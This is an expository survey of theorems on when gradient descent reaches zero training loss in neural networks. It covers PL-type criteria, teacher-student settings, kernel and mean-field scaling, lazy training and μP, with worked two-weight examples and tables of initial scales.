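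A network with two or more layers and no biases cannot satisfy the inequality everywhere. At zero weights the gradient vanishes, while the loss is positive unless all the targets are zero. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, a revised version of a 2022 paper, therefore asks for it only in a ball of radius r around the starting weights θ₀. Let a be the smallest value of ‖∇R‖²/R in the ball, leaving out points where the loss is already zero. If

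4R(θ₀) < r²a

then gradient flow stays in the ball and converges to a point with zero loss, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−at). The theorem does not assume that the ball contains such a point. Its existence is part of the conclusion.

The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how far the weights move. By the chain rule, √R changes at the rate −‖∇R‖²/(2√R). Inside the ball, √R is at most ‖∇R‖/√a, so √R falls at a rate of at least (√a/2)·‖∇R‖. The weights move at speed ‖∇R‖, so √R falls by at least √a/2 per unit of distance. Since √R cannot go below zero, the path has length at most 2√(R(θ₀)/a), which the criterion makes smaller than r. The weights therefore never reach the edge of the ball, and the inequality holds for the whole run.

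The same conclusion holds for gradient descent with a small enough constant step size. The theorem's upper bound on the step size shrinks as the number of weights grows.

### The criterion for two weights

For a network with two weights and a target slope of 1, the loss R(u, v) = (uv − 1)² allows an exact calculation. Its gradient is 2(uv − 1)·(v, u), so

‖∇R‖²/R = 4(u² + v²)

The ratio is four times the squared distance from the origin. Suppose training starts at u = v = b, which is √2·b from the origin. In a ball of radius r around this start that doesn't reach the origin, the smallest ratio is a = 4(√2·b − r)². The product r²a is largest at r = b/√2, where it equals b⁴. The criterion then becomes 4(b² − 1)² < b⁴, which holds for b between √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 and √2 ≈ 1.414.

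| Start b | 4R(θ₀) | Largest r²a | Criterion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 0.0001 | no |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.0625 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.66 | yes |
| 1.3 | 1.90 | 2.86 | yes |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | no |

Gradient flow succeeds in all five cases because the weights stay equal and converge to 1 from every b > 0. The criterion is therefore sufficient but far from necessary.

The ball must contain a solution, and the nearest one is (1, 1), at a distance of √2·(1 − b) from the starting point. It must also exclude the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. No ball meets both conditions if b is 0.5 or less. For b between 0.5 and 0.816, such balls exist, but the gradient inside them is too small for the proof to work.

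The problem gets worse with depth. In a network of L layers without biases, the ball must again exclude the origin, so r can be at most of order α. The gradient at the start is of order α^(L−1), so a is at most of order α^(2L−2), and r²a is at most of order α^(2L), while the loss stays close to that of the zero function. With four layers, making the initial weights ten times smaller shrinks r²a by a factor of about 10⁸.

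Above 1.414 the criterion fails because the initial output b² overshoots the target and makes the loss large. Starting at u = 0, v = A avoids both difficulties because the output is zero for every A. The loss is then 1, the best radius is A/2, and r²a = A⁴/4, so the criterion holds for every A > 2. It also holds if the target slope is −1. Since u starts at zero and can move in either direction, no weight has to cross zero, as one does in Shamir's chain.

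This start has two drawbacks when A = 10. The weights barely change, with the first moving from 0 to 0.1 and the second from 10 to only about 10.0005. The curvature at the solution is also about 200, so gradient descent is stable there only for learning rates below 0.01.

### A guaranteed start for deep networks

Chatterjee's theorem for deep networks takes the same approach. The first weight matrix and all biases start at zero, all entries of the intermediate weight matrices start positive, and every output weight starts at or above some threshold A₀. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, with σ(0) = 0, like tanh. If the n training inputs are linearly independent, gradient flow and gradient descent with small enough steps both reach zero training loss for any width and depth.

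To check the criterion, Chatterjee bounds ‖∇R‖²/R from below by 4/n times the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix. The entries of this matrix are the inner products of the network's gradients on pairs of training examples. If the eigenvalue is positive, ∇R is zero only when the network's errors on all n examples are zero.

The first layer alone is enough to make it positive, because the inputs are linearly independent and the terms in the first-layer derivatives cannot cancel. The derivative of the output with respect to a first-layer weight is the input entry that weight multiplies, times a sum of products of later weights and activation slopes. These products could cancel if the later weights had mixed signs, but here the later weights and the slopes are all positive. Increasing the output weights strengthens the gradient without raising the initial loss, because the first layer starts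 at zero and so the initial output is zero.

The threshold A₀ has an explicit formula that depends on the data, the widths, the depth and the activations. It grows as the inputs come closer to being linearly dependent. For the two-weight example, the formula gives 5.5, although the direct calculation shows that anything above 2 is enough.

Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this limits the training set to at most 784 of the 60,000 images. Plain linear regression also fits every target exactly on such data, so the theorem concerns whether gradient descent finds a fit where an exact fit is easy to find. Chatterjee makes no claim about ordinary deep learning, where examples far outnumber input dimensions, or about the error on new data.

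Even on such easy data, the strictly increasing activation matters. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a counterexample with a single ReLU neuron and two training examples. The first example has a positive target, but the neuron starts inactive on it, so it contributes no gradient. If the two inputs have a negative inner product, each step towards fitting the second example pushes the neuron further from becoming active on the first. Gradient descent ends at a local minimum that is not global. When the input dimension is much larger than the number of examples, random inputs satisfy the conditions with constant probability.

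### Random starts and Chatterjee's experiment

For random Gaussian weights, Chatterjee proves only that gradient descent succeeds with positive probability. The proof requires the first-layer weights to be small and all later weights to fall between 2M and 3M, for some M of at least 1.

This event is extremely rare. In a network with two hidden layers of width 5 and initial weights of variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, the 30 weights after the first layer each have a standard deviation of 0.45. The chance that any given weight lies between 2 and 3 is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance that all 30 do is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The probability of success is at least as high as the chance of this event, and may be far higher.

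Chatterjee tested networks of this shape on small synthetic datasets, using a smooth version of leaky ReLU and 4,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. The loss curves were averaged over five random seeds. From the theory-guided start, which had a zero first layer, entries of 0.5 in the second layer and entries of 1 in the output layer, the loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude. Ordinary Gaussian starts did not consistently reach zero error. Gaussian starts whose weights after the first layer were restricted to the range from 2M to 3M behaved much more like the theory-guided one. At width 10, the random starts improved but could still be noticeably slower.

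Chatterjee also varied the size of the initial output weights while keeping the rest of the theory-guided initialization. Small output weights slowed training substantially, but above a certain size the loss fell quickly.

The experiment supports the general recipe more than the theorem. When the second layer starts at 0.5, the formula for A₀ always gives more than 1.25, so the main run, with output weights of 1, was outside the guarantee. All the starts also used the same learning rate. Larger output weights increase the gradient for the first layer, so a higher learning rate might have produced part of the same gain. The 4,000 steps of 0.001 cover only four units of gradient-flow time, which is too short to tell whether a run is in a trap or on a plateau.

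### When the gradient is noisy

Stochastic gradient descent can leave the ball by chance, so Chatterjee's criterion alone does not guarantee convergence. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (An and Lu, 2023) adds two assumptions. The variance of the gradient noise must be at most proportional to the loss, and the loss must stay above some positive value near the edge of the ball. Then, if the initial loss is small enough, the run stays in the ball with probability as close to one as desired, and the loss falls exponentially.

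The first assumption means the noise fades as the fit improves, which is plausible if the network can fit every example exactly. An and Lu show that if the noise is only bounded, convergence within the ball can fail even when the step size shrinks over time.

*Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* (2024) extends the criterion to a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent. The extension adds conditions that are harder to check, and the paper verifies them only for linear networks.

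### Starting from a low loss

Another kind of guarantee applies once the loss is already low, wherever the weights are. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, proved one for the teacher–student setting, in which the targets come from a fixed "teacher" network and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. The teacher computes

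Σᵢ |vᵢ·x|

with k neurons v₁, …, v_k, and the student computes Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖·|wⱼ·x| with m ≥ k neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the average squared error over the whole input distribution.

Zhou and colleagues showed that gradient descent with small enough steps always reaches zero loss if the starting loss is below a certain threshold. Every student neuron ends up pointing in the direction of some teacher neuron. The threshold depends on the number of teacher neurons, their lengths and the angles between them, but not on the number of student neurons.

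The proof cannot use the PL inequality. Suppose two student neurons lie on opposite sides of one teacher neuron, each at a small angle δ to it, and their contributions add up to the teacher's vector. The student's output is then exactly right except on a thin wedge of inputs where the three neurons' pre-activations don't all have the same sign. The wedge has probability of order δ, and the error inside it is also of order δ, so the loss is of order δ³. The gradient is at most of order δ², so ‖∇R‖²/R is at most of order δ. This ratio goes to zero as the student approaches the solution, so a ball that reaches such solutions has a = 0, and Chatterjee's criterion fails even very close to a perfect fit.

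Zhou and colleagues proved a weaker bound instead:

‖∇R‖ ≥ κR

The constant κ depends on the teacher but not on the student's width. This bound also rules out spurious stationary points below the threshold, but it only guarantees that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t, rather than exponentially. Each halving of the loss can therefore take twice as long as the one before.

The theorem uses the absolute value instead of ReLU as the activation because, with ReLU, a student can fit the teacher perfectly and still contain neurons that match none of the teacher's. The student's output weights cannot be negative, so two neurons cannot cancel each other. A version of the theorem also covers training on random batches, but each step needs a large batch of fresh examples.

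### Reaching the low-loss region

A small random start does not normally meet the condition, because its loss is close to that of the zero function. Zhou and colleagues gave two ways of finding a start below the threshold. The simpler one draws many neurons in random directions and fits their lengths by least squares. With inputs of dimension d, a teacher whose longest neuron has length V and a target loss of ε, this takes a number of neurons of order

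(kV/√ε)^d · k

If the bracket is 10, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁰ neurons for a teacher with three neurons in 20 dimensions. The second method first uses data to estimate the subspace spanned by the teacher's neurons and draws directions only within it. This changes the exponent from d to k, so the same example needs about 3,000 neurons.

Both methods work by placing at least one student neuron close to each teacher neuron, whereas early alignment in the three-point ReLU example leaves no neurons where they are needed to fit the data.

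*Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (2022) proves convergence for a method that starts with noisy gradient descent. The noisy phase lowers the loss until every teacher neuron has a student neuron near it. Ordinary gradient descent then converges from there, because the loss is strongly convex around the teacher's weights.

### One random start in a simplified network

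If a random start rarely meets the condition of a local theorem, a high chance of success requires many independent restarts. Restarting is infeasible when a start satisfies Chatterjee's condition with probability 10⁻¹⁶⁰. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert, 2022) proves that one random start is enough in a much simpler setting, where the networks have one input, one hidden layer of width m and one output, and training changes only the biases.

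One of their two theorems uses the clipping activation, which is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1 and the identity in between. The target must be a strictly increasing function. For constants c and κ > 0 that do not depend on the width, and a random C that may, gradient flow satisfies

loss at time t ≤ c·m^(−κ) + C/t

at all times, with probability at least 1 − c·m^(−κ). The loss need not reach zero, but in a wide network it ends close to zero. The surface has many bad local minima even though only the biases move, and with high probability the flow avoids them all.

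The starting weights are far from standard. The hidden weights and biases have a typical size of m to a power above 2.75, where m is the network's width, and the output weights have a typical size of m to a power between −1 and −0.75. At width 100, the hidden weights could be about 400,000 and the output weights about 0.03.

Roughly, the reason is that such large hidden weights make each neuron's output almost a step, with its position set by the neuron's bias. All the steps go up, because the weights are positive by construction. As the network gets wider, the combined height of the steps grows while each step shrinks. At a stationary point, the error averages to zero over the short interval in which a neuron rises, so the network's output, a staircase, crosses the target at each step. Between neighbouring steps, the error is at most about the height of one step. Steps that pile up in the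 same place could leave a larger error, but moving them apart can lower the loss. The proof uses a theorem on saddles to show that gradient flow avoids such stationary points from almost every start.

The second theorem covers ReLU under stricter conditions, including a convex target, and applies when only the biases of the hidden neurons are trained. The weights shrink slowly as the width grows. At width 100, the weights can be about 0.4 and the biases about 0.016.

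Because the weights stay fixed, these networks cannot get stuck near zero weights or collapse to them. The theorems therefore have little bearing on how a small α affects ordinary training. Ibragimov and colleagues also note that their proofs require gradient flow and exact knowledge of the input distribution, and they regard extending the result to trained weights as extremely hard. In simulations, they trained all the parameters with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, using standard initialization rules and up to three hidden layers. Training typically ended at good points that were not global minima, and they conjecture that the same mechanism explains this.

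Later work, partly by the same researchers, concentrates on the negative side of this finding. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) bounds the probability that a random start has a hidden ReLU layer in which every weight and bias is negative. Any such layer after the first receives no negative inputs, so it outputs only zeros and passes back no gradient. With symmetric random parameters and layers of width 3, the chance is 1 in 4,096 per layer. The chance of at least one such layer is about 0.24% with ten layers and about 91% with 10,000. The effect is negligible in wide networks of ordinary depth, since at width 100 the chance per layer is 2^(−10,100). *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) considers the loss value instead of global minimisers and finds that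 both optimisers can fail to approach the lowest possible loss in deep networks.

### Almost every start in a general architecture

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, makes the broadest claim about starting points, with a theorem that covers almost every initial setting of the weights. It applies to networks built from fully connected, convolutional, attention and normalisation blocks, including a standard form of the transformer. Every block must be an analytic function, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not. One layer near the output must have more than N·d neurons, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of outputs per example. The other layers can be narrow.

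Wang stacks the gradients of all N·d outputs into a matrix J and uses the smallest eigenvalue μ of JJᵀ. At every step of gradient descent,

‖∇R‖² ≥ (2μ/N) · R

This has the form of the PL inequality, but with a constant that changes along the path. The determinant of JJᵀ is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Therefore, if μ is positive somewhere, it is positive for almost all weights. Wang also shows that gradient descent from almost every starting point never reaches a point where μ is zero, if we exclude finitely many learning rates and allow an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks.

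By the theorem, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches weights where the gradient's norm is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The theorem also requires a condition on the loss near some stationary point. For any positive ε, some constant satisfies this condition, but a small ε can require a large constant and therefore a small learning rate.

A second theorem guarantees that every stationary point outside the exceptional set is a global minimum with zero loss. At a stationary point, the rows of J, each weighted by its error, sum to zero. If the rows are linearly independent, this is possible only when every error is zero.

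Even together, the two theorems do not guarantee zero loss from almost every start. As Wang points out, a run can stay outside the exceptional set and still approach a stationary point inside it. The constant μ can shrink along the way. If the loss falls by 1/4 of its current value at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it decreases at every step but never falls below half its starting value.

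### How this fits with the failures of small starts

Wang's theorem does not cover the ReLU failures because ReLU is not analytic. In Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, every neuron ends up active on all three points or on none. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is then the same linear function of the input vector at all three points. The input vectors have two dimensions, including the constant, so the three gradients are linearly dependent and μ = 0. This holds at any width, throughout a region of parameter space with positive volume. With an analytic activation, μ cannot be zero throughout such a region if it is positive anywhere.

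Smoothing the activation removes the exact zero, but μ can still be very small. Wang's theorem gives no lower bound on μ and covers only full-batch gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out the incomplete fits that Boursier and Flammarion saw with GELU.

Width explains other cases, such as Kolen and Pollack's XOR networks, which had two hidden neurons for four examples, fewer than the theorem requires. Narrow networks can have spurious minima even with smooth activations.

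The conclusion no longer holds with weight decay, because gradient descent can then get stuck at zero weights. At a stationary point, the gradient of the data loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so the errors don't have to be zero even when the rows of J are independent. Wang's loss contains no penalty, and the paper leaves weight decay to future work.

The theorem is compatible with plateaus near zero weights because it sets no useful limit on training time. For the four-layer chain with all weights at 0.01 and a target slope of 1, the quantity that corresponds to μ is 4 × 10⁻¹². With a learning rate of 0.01, the inequality at the start guarantees only that the loss falls by about one part in 10¹³ per step. The chain actually escapes after about 500,000 steps, because μ grows with the weights. The theorem's stopping condition can also be met on the plateau. The chain's initial gradient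 norm is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, so with a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁵ it meets the condition before the first step.

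## Theorems for very wide networks: how initial variance should scale with width

Wang's theorem leaves open whether the constant in the PL inequality shrinks towards zero during training. In a very wide network, random initial weights can keep that constant almost unchanged throughout training, and gradient descent then reaches zero loss at a known rate. This happens only if the initial variance does not shrink too fast as the width grows. If it shrinks faster, the network learns features, but the guarantees are weaker, and in deep networks training may never start.

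### Two scalings of a two-layer network

Consider a two-layer network with an extra factor s in front of its output,

f(x) = s · Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

where the sum runs over the m hidden neurons and all weights start at random with a size of about one. The terms have random signs, so they partly cancel and the sum has a size of about √m. If s = 1/√m, the output starts at about 1 whatever the width. If s = 1/m, it starts at about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

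The two scalings also differ in how far the weights must move to fit the data. When training shifts every neuron by a distance δ in a helpful direction, the shifts add up instead of cancelling, so the output changes by about s·m·δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes δ = 1/(s·m). With 10,000 neurons, this is 0.01 for s = 1/√m, so the weights stay within about 1% of where they started and training is in the kernel regime. For s = 1/m it is 1, so the weights change by as much as their own size, which is feature learning. Theorists call the 1/m scaling mean-field because each neuron responds to the average of all the others. It needs a learning rate m times larger, since the factor 1/m also shrinks the gradients.

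If we absorb the factor s into the output weights, the first scaling gives them a variance of order 1/m, as He's rule does, and the second gives them a variance of order 1/m². Boursier and Flammarion start the weights of both layers at a size of about α/√m, which is equivalent to mean-field scaling with an extra factor α². The failure they found on three data points, which occurs at every width, therefore happens in mean-field networks whose initial weights are too small.

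### Why the loss falls exponentially in the kernel regime

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for a ReLU network with s = 1/√m. The hidden weights start as standard Gaussians, the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1 at random, and the inputs have length one. Gradient flow trains the hidden weights on the loss R = ½Σ(uᵢ − yᵢ)², where uᵢ is the network's prediction for example i. The predictions then follow the equation

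du/dt = H(t)(y − u)

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (share of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ)

H is the matrix of inner products between the network's gradients on pairs of examples, which Chatterjee and Wang also used. The factor 1/√m enters it twice, so its entries are averages over the neurons and stay about the same size as the width grows. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2 for some λ₀ > 0, then the PL inequality ‖∇R‖² ≥ λ₀R holds, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

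The proof has to show that the eigenvalue starts above this level and stays there. At the start, H is close to its infinite-width limit, whose entries are

xᵢ·xⱼ · (π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs. Du and colleagues define λ₀ as the smallest eigenvalue of this limit and prove that it is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs at right angles, λ₀ is 0.5. For two inputs 10 degrees apart it is only 0.035, so similar examples with different labels can take a long time to fit.

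During training, each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the size of the current error, where n is the number of examples. While the error falls exponentially, the total distance stays at most of order n/(λ₀√m). H changes only if neurons switch on or off at a data point. A neuron that moves a distance of at most r can switch only if it started close to the switching point, which has probability at most about 0.8r. A wide network therefore has few switches, so the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 and the error keeps falling. This argument is not circular, because if the eigenvalue ever fell to λ₀/2, the bounds would hold up to the first such moment and imply that it was still above λ₀/2.

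The required width is of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With n = 1,000 examples, the n⁶ factor alone is 10¹⁸. Du and colleagues expected a sharper analysis to reduce the required width. In their experiments on 1,000 random points with random labels, wider networks converged faster, fewer neurons switched, and the weights moved less. The theorem also covers gradient descent with steps of order λ₀/n², and a slightly larger width is enough when both layers train.

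The required width also depends on the initial scale. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) restates the theorem for hidden weights with standard deviation α and requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴α²δ³), so making the initial weights ten times smaller raises the required width 100 times. With smaller weights, more neurons start close to switching on or off, so the proof must keep each neuron's movement smaller.

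Holzmüller and Steinwart's networks fail under He's rule at large width because they violate the condition λ₀ > 0. Their biases start at zero, so every neuron is active on all the positive inputs or on none. The gradients at three positive inputs then span only two dimensions, so the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is zero. With random biases, the neurons would switch on at different inputs, and λ₀ could be positive.

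### A large output scale has the same effect

Width is only one way to reach this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model can train in this way, which they call lazy, if its output has a large enough scale. Let h(w₀) be the model's output at the starting weights, y* the target, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if the ratio

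‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than one. The model can then fit the target before its first derivatives change noticeably, so it behaves like a linear model around its start.

For the two-weight network uv with target 1, the ratio is |uv − 1|/(u² + v²). At Chatterjee's starting point, u = 0 and v = 10, the ratio is 0.01 and the weights barely move. At u = v = 0.1, it is about 50, and both weights have to grow to ten times their initial size.

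If a model's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a constant B leaves the distance to the target unchanged. The second derivatives grow by a factor of B and the squared first derivatives by B², so the ratio shrinks like 1/B. The output of a ReLU network without biases scales as α^L, so a large α makes training lazy at any width, provided that the initial output does not grow as well. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Chizat and colleagues bounded the average ratio by a multiple of 1/√m + 1/(s·m). This bound vanishes as the width grows if s = 1/√m, but at the critical scaling s = 1/m the second term stays at one.

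Lazy training reaches a global minimum only if the model has enough weights to fit every target through small changes to the initial weights. Chizat and colleagues proved that gradient flow otherwise still converges exponentially fast, but to a local minimum that is generally not global. They also observed this in experiments with two-layer networks trained on the error over the whole input distribution. Better weights may exist farther from the start, but lazy training does not move the weights that far. A large initial scale can therefore also leave training stuck, for reasons unrelated to the saddle at zero.

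### What a large start costs in test error

A lazy network can fit its training data exactly and still predict new data badly. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional inputs, with targets from a teacher network of three neurons. The training loss ended near zero at both small and large initial variances, but the test error rose with the variance until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. The hidden neurons aligned with the teacher's directions when the variance was small but hardly moved when it was large, so the network then had to combine random features. Deep convolutional networks, the standard type for images, also lost accuracy as they became lazy, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

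A second problem comes from the random function that the network computes before training. For example, if a linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is trained on the single point x = (1, 0) with target 1, gradient descent moves θ₁ to 1 and never changes θ₂. The prediction for a new input (0, 1) is therefore the random initial value of θ₂.

Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, proved the same for very wide ReLU networks of any depth. Up to an error of order 1/√m, the trained network is the sum of two functions. The first is the simplest function that fits the data, as measured by the kernel, and does not depend on the initial scale. The second is left over from the random initial weights, and is zero on the training examples but generally not on new inputs. Without random biases, the second function grows like α^L, so doubling α in a network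 with three weight layers makes it eight times larger. This growth cannot be detected from the training error, which is zero in every case.

In their experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones, all networks reached a training error of 10⁻⁵, but the test error depended considerably on α. They suggest training first at a standard scale, then repeating the run from the same random draw with the weights some tens of percent smaller. They would keep shrinking the weights as long as the validation error improves and training does not become impractically slow.

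Another remedy, which they attribute to earlier work, doubles the network so that the outputs of the two halves cancel at the start. This removes the leftover function but not the first problem. Chizat and colleagues kept the initial output bounded in their teacher experiment, so the leftover function is unlikely to explain why the test error rose there.

### How wide a deep network must be

The argument for the kernel regime extends to deep networks because H becomes a sum of matrices, one per layer, with no negative eigenvalues, so it is enough for one layer's matrix to have its smallest eigenvalue far enough above zero. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a wide network the inner products between the activations of different examples differ from their infinite-width values by roughly 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. These deviations can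 grow from layer to layer. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) reports that this approach needs a width of n⁴ times an exponential in the depth L for smooth activations, while other early proofs for ReLU networks need a width of order n³⁰L³⁰.

For linear networks Du and Hu found a much milder condition. The starting weights follow Glorot's rule, and the width must be at least of order

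L · r · κ³ · d · (1 + ‖Φ‖²)

apart from logarithmic terms. Here r is the rank of the input data, κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs, d the number of outputs and Φ the best linear map. Gradient descent then comes within ε of the lowest possible loss after about κ·log(1/ε) steps, as many as plain linear regression needs, at any depth. The theorem makes no assumption about the data or the target.

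Shamir's chain of width one needs exponentially many steps from the same kind of start, because the product of its weights is usually tiny. But a product of wide random matrices passes signals in every relevant direction at nearly full strength if the width grows in proportion to the depth. Du and Hu prove that this remains true throughout training.

The condition is sufficient, but it is not known whether it is necessary. With 50 layers, r = 10, κ = 2, ten outputs and ‖Φ‖ = 1, it gives a width of 80,000 times an unspecified constant.

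### Global convergence in the mean-field regime

Proofs in the kernel regime work because the weights barely move. In the mean-field regime the weights move more, so Chizat and Bach's theorem on infinitely wide two-layer networks uses a different argument. With s = 1/m, such a network is an average over a distribution of neurons. The loss is convex in this distribution because the output depends linearly on the distribution, even though the loss is not convex in the weights. Gradient flow moves the neurons, and a partial differential equation describes how their distribution changes.

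This flow can converge only to a global minimum if, roughly, the initial neurons point in every direction, as they do with Gaussian weights. Training can destroy this spread of directions in ReLU networks trained on finitely many points, as Boursier and Flammarion's example shows.

The theorem does not prove that the flow converges, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor the number of neurons a finite network needs to follow the infinite one. *Scaling Limits of Neural Networks with the Xavier Initialization* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2019) compares the 1/m scaling with 1/√m. With s = 1/√m, stochastic gradient descent on a very wide network follows a linear equation, and the training error goes to zero if the examples are distinct and the activation is sigmoid-like. With s = 1/m, the limiting equation need not lead to zero training error. Later work has found explicit convergence rates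 for some mean-field networks, including ones whose weights also receive random noise during training.

### A map of initial scales

The initial weights can also scale with other powers of the width m, with typical size m^(−p) for the output weights and m^(−q) for the hidden weights. When both layers have the same learning rate, *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) sorts the combinations of p and q by how much the hidden weights change relative to their initial size. As the width grows, this relative change goes to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime and goes to infinity in the condensed regime. In the condensed regime, the active neurons gather in a few directions, as they do in early alignment.

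Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved where the boundaries lie for smooth activations. In terms of p and q, the regimes are:

| Regime | Condition |
|---|---|
| Linear | p + q < 1, or q < ½ |
| Condensed | p + q > 1 and q > ½ |
| Critical | the boundary between them |

The first condition comes from a counting argument. The output sums over m neurons, each with an output weight of size m^(−p), so each hidden weight vector has to move by about m^(p−1) to change the output by one. Relative to the vector's initial size m^(−q), this change is m^(p+q−1), which vanishes as m grows if p + q < 1. The second condition, q < ½, covers networks whose hidden weights are large enough that the output layer alone can fit the data. The output weights may then grow by a large factor while the hidden features stay as they were.

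He's rule sets p = ½ and q = 0, because the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows. This puts very wide two-layer networks in the linear regime. When the width is much larger than the input and there is one output, Glorot's rule gives both layers a variance of about 2/m, so p = q = ½, which is on the critical boundary. Confusingly, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos call the 1/√m scaling "Xavier", which is Glorot's first name.

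If p = q, α shrinks as the width grows when their shared value is above ½. At p = q = 1 and a width of 10,000, the weights have a size of 10⁻⁴, and α in Boursier and Flammarion's sense is 0.01. Chen, Li and colleagues' theorem for this regime requires a non-zero signal strength Γ and covers only the start of training, during which all hidden weight vectors grow along the single direction Σyᵢxᵢ until this component dominates them. When the output weights are at most as large as the hidden ones, the time this takes grows like log m. Since α is a power of the width, this is the same wait of order log(1/α) as for two-layer networks. In experiments with tanh networks of 50,000 to 1.6 million neurons, the measured times grew in proportion to log m.

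### Deep mean-field networks start at a stationary point

Mean-field scaling gives the weights in every layer except the first a standard deviation of 1/m, where m is the width, and keeps the first layer's weights at size one. Global convergence proofs cover this scaling with independent zero-mean weights for networks with two and three weight layers. Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, proved that with the same initialization, four or more weight layers, a smooth activation with φ(0) = 0 and the usual mean-field learning rates, the output of the infinitely wide network starts at zero and stays there after any number of steps.

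The middle matrices, those between the first and the last, cause this. An m × m matrix with random entries of size 1/m shrinks a signal by a factor of about √m, both forward and backward. With L weight layers, the gradient for a middle matrix passes through the L − 3 other middle matrices, so its update shrinks like m^(−(L−3)/2). With three weight layers there are no others, and the single middle matrix gets a full-sized update. The gradients for the first and last layers pass through all L − 2 middle matrices, so their updates shrink like m^(−(L−2)/2). At width 10,000 with four weight layers, the updates are therefore 100 times too small in the middle layers and 10,000 times too small in the first and last layers.

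At any finite width this is a plateau, and the chain with one weight per layer gives a rough estimate of its length. Once we account for the learning rates, the first and last layers act like weights of size one and the L − 2 middle layers like weights of size α = 1/√m, so we can use the escape times of a chain with L − 2 layers. At width 10,000, where α = 0.01, escape takes about 4 units of time for four weight layers, 98 for five and 5,000 for six. The escape time grows like log m for four layers, √m for five and m for six. This agrees with Jacot and colleagues' observation that plateaus lengthen with width when the variance shrinks faster than 1/m.

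Hajjar and colleagues fix this by taking one very large first step. For ReLU networks, they multiply the usual learning rates by m^((L−3)/2) for the middle matrices and by m^((L−2)/2) for the first and last layers, which cancels the missing factors. The rates must return to their usual values from the second step on, because the first step has already brought the signals up to normal size and another step that large would make them explode. They proved that no learning rates with a fixed dependence on the width can both bring the signals up to normal size and then keep them from exploding. Their theorems need a smoother activation, such as the square of ReLU, but in their experiments the method also worked for ReLU networks with more than four layers. They recommend a large first batch because the first step depends entirely on the examples in it.

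They also analysed two other ways to leave the stationary point, both of which harm learning. If the random weights have a non-zero mean, ordinary learning rates are enough to leave it, but in the infinite-width limit all entries of an inner weight matrix change by the same amount, so each inner layer has only one effective parameter. If the biases start at size one instead of 1/m, they dominate the signal, and the output depends only weakly on the input.

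### The maximal update parametrisation

Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which keeps the signal from vanishing in the middle layers while still letting the features change. It uses the mean-field variance only for the output layer. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares μP's rules for stochastic gradient descent with those of the other scalings. The table leaves out constants, and η is a base learning rate that does not depend on the width.

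| Scaling | Variance: first, middle, last layer | Learning rate: first, middle, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1/m, 1/m | η/m, η/m, η/m |
| Kernel | 1, 1/m, 1/m | η, η/m, η/m |
| Mean-field | 1, 1/m², 1/m² | ηm, η, η/m |
| μP | 1, 1/m, 1/m² | ηm, η, η/m |

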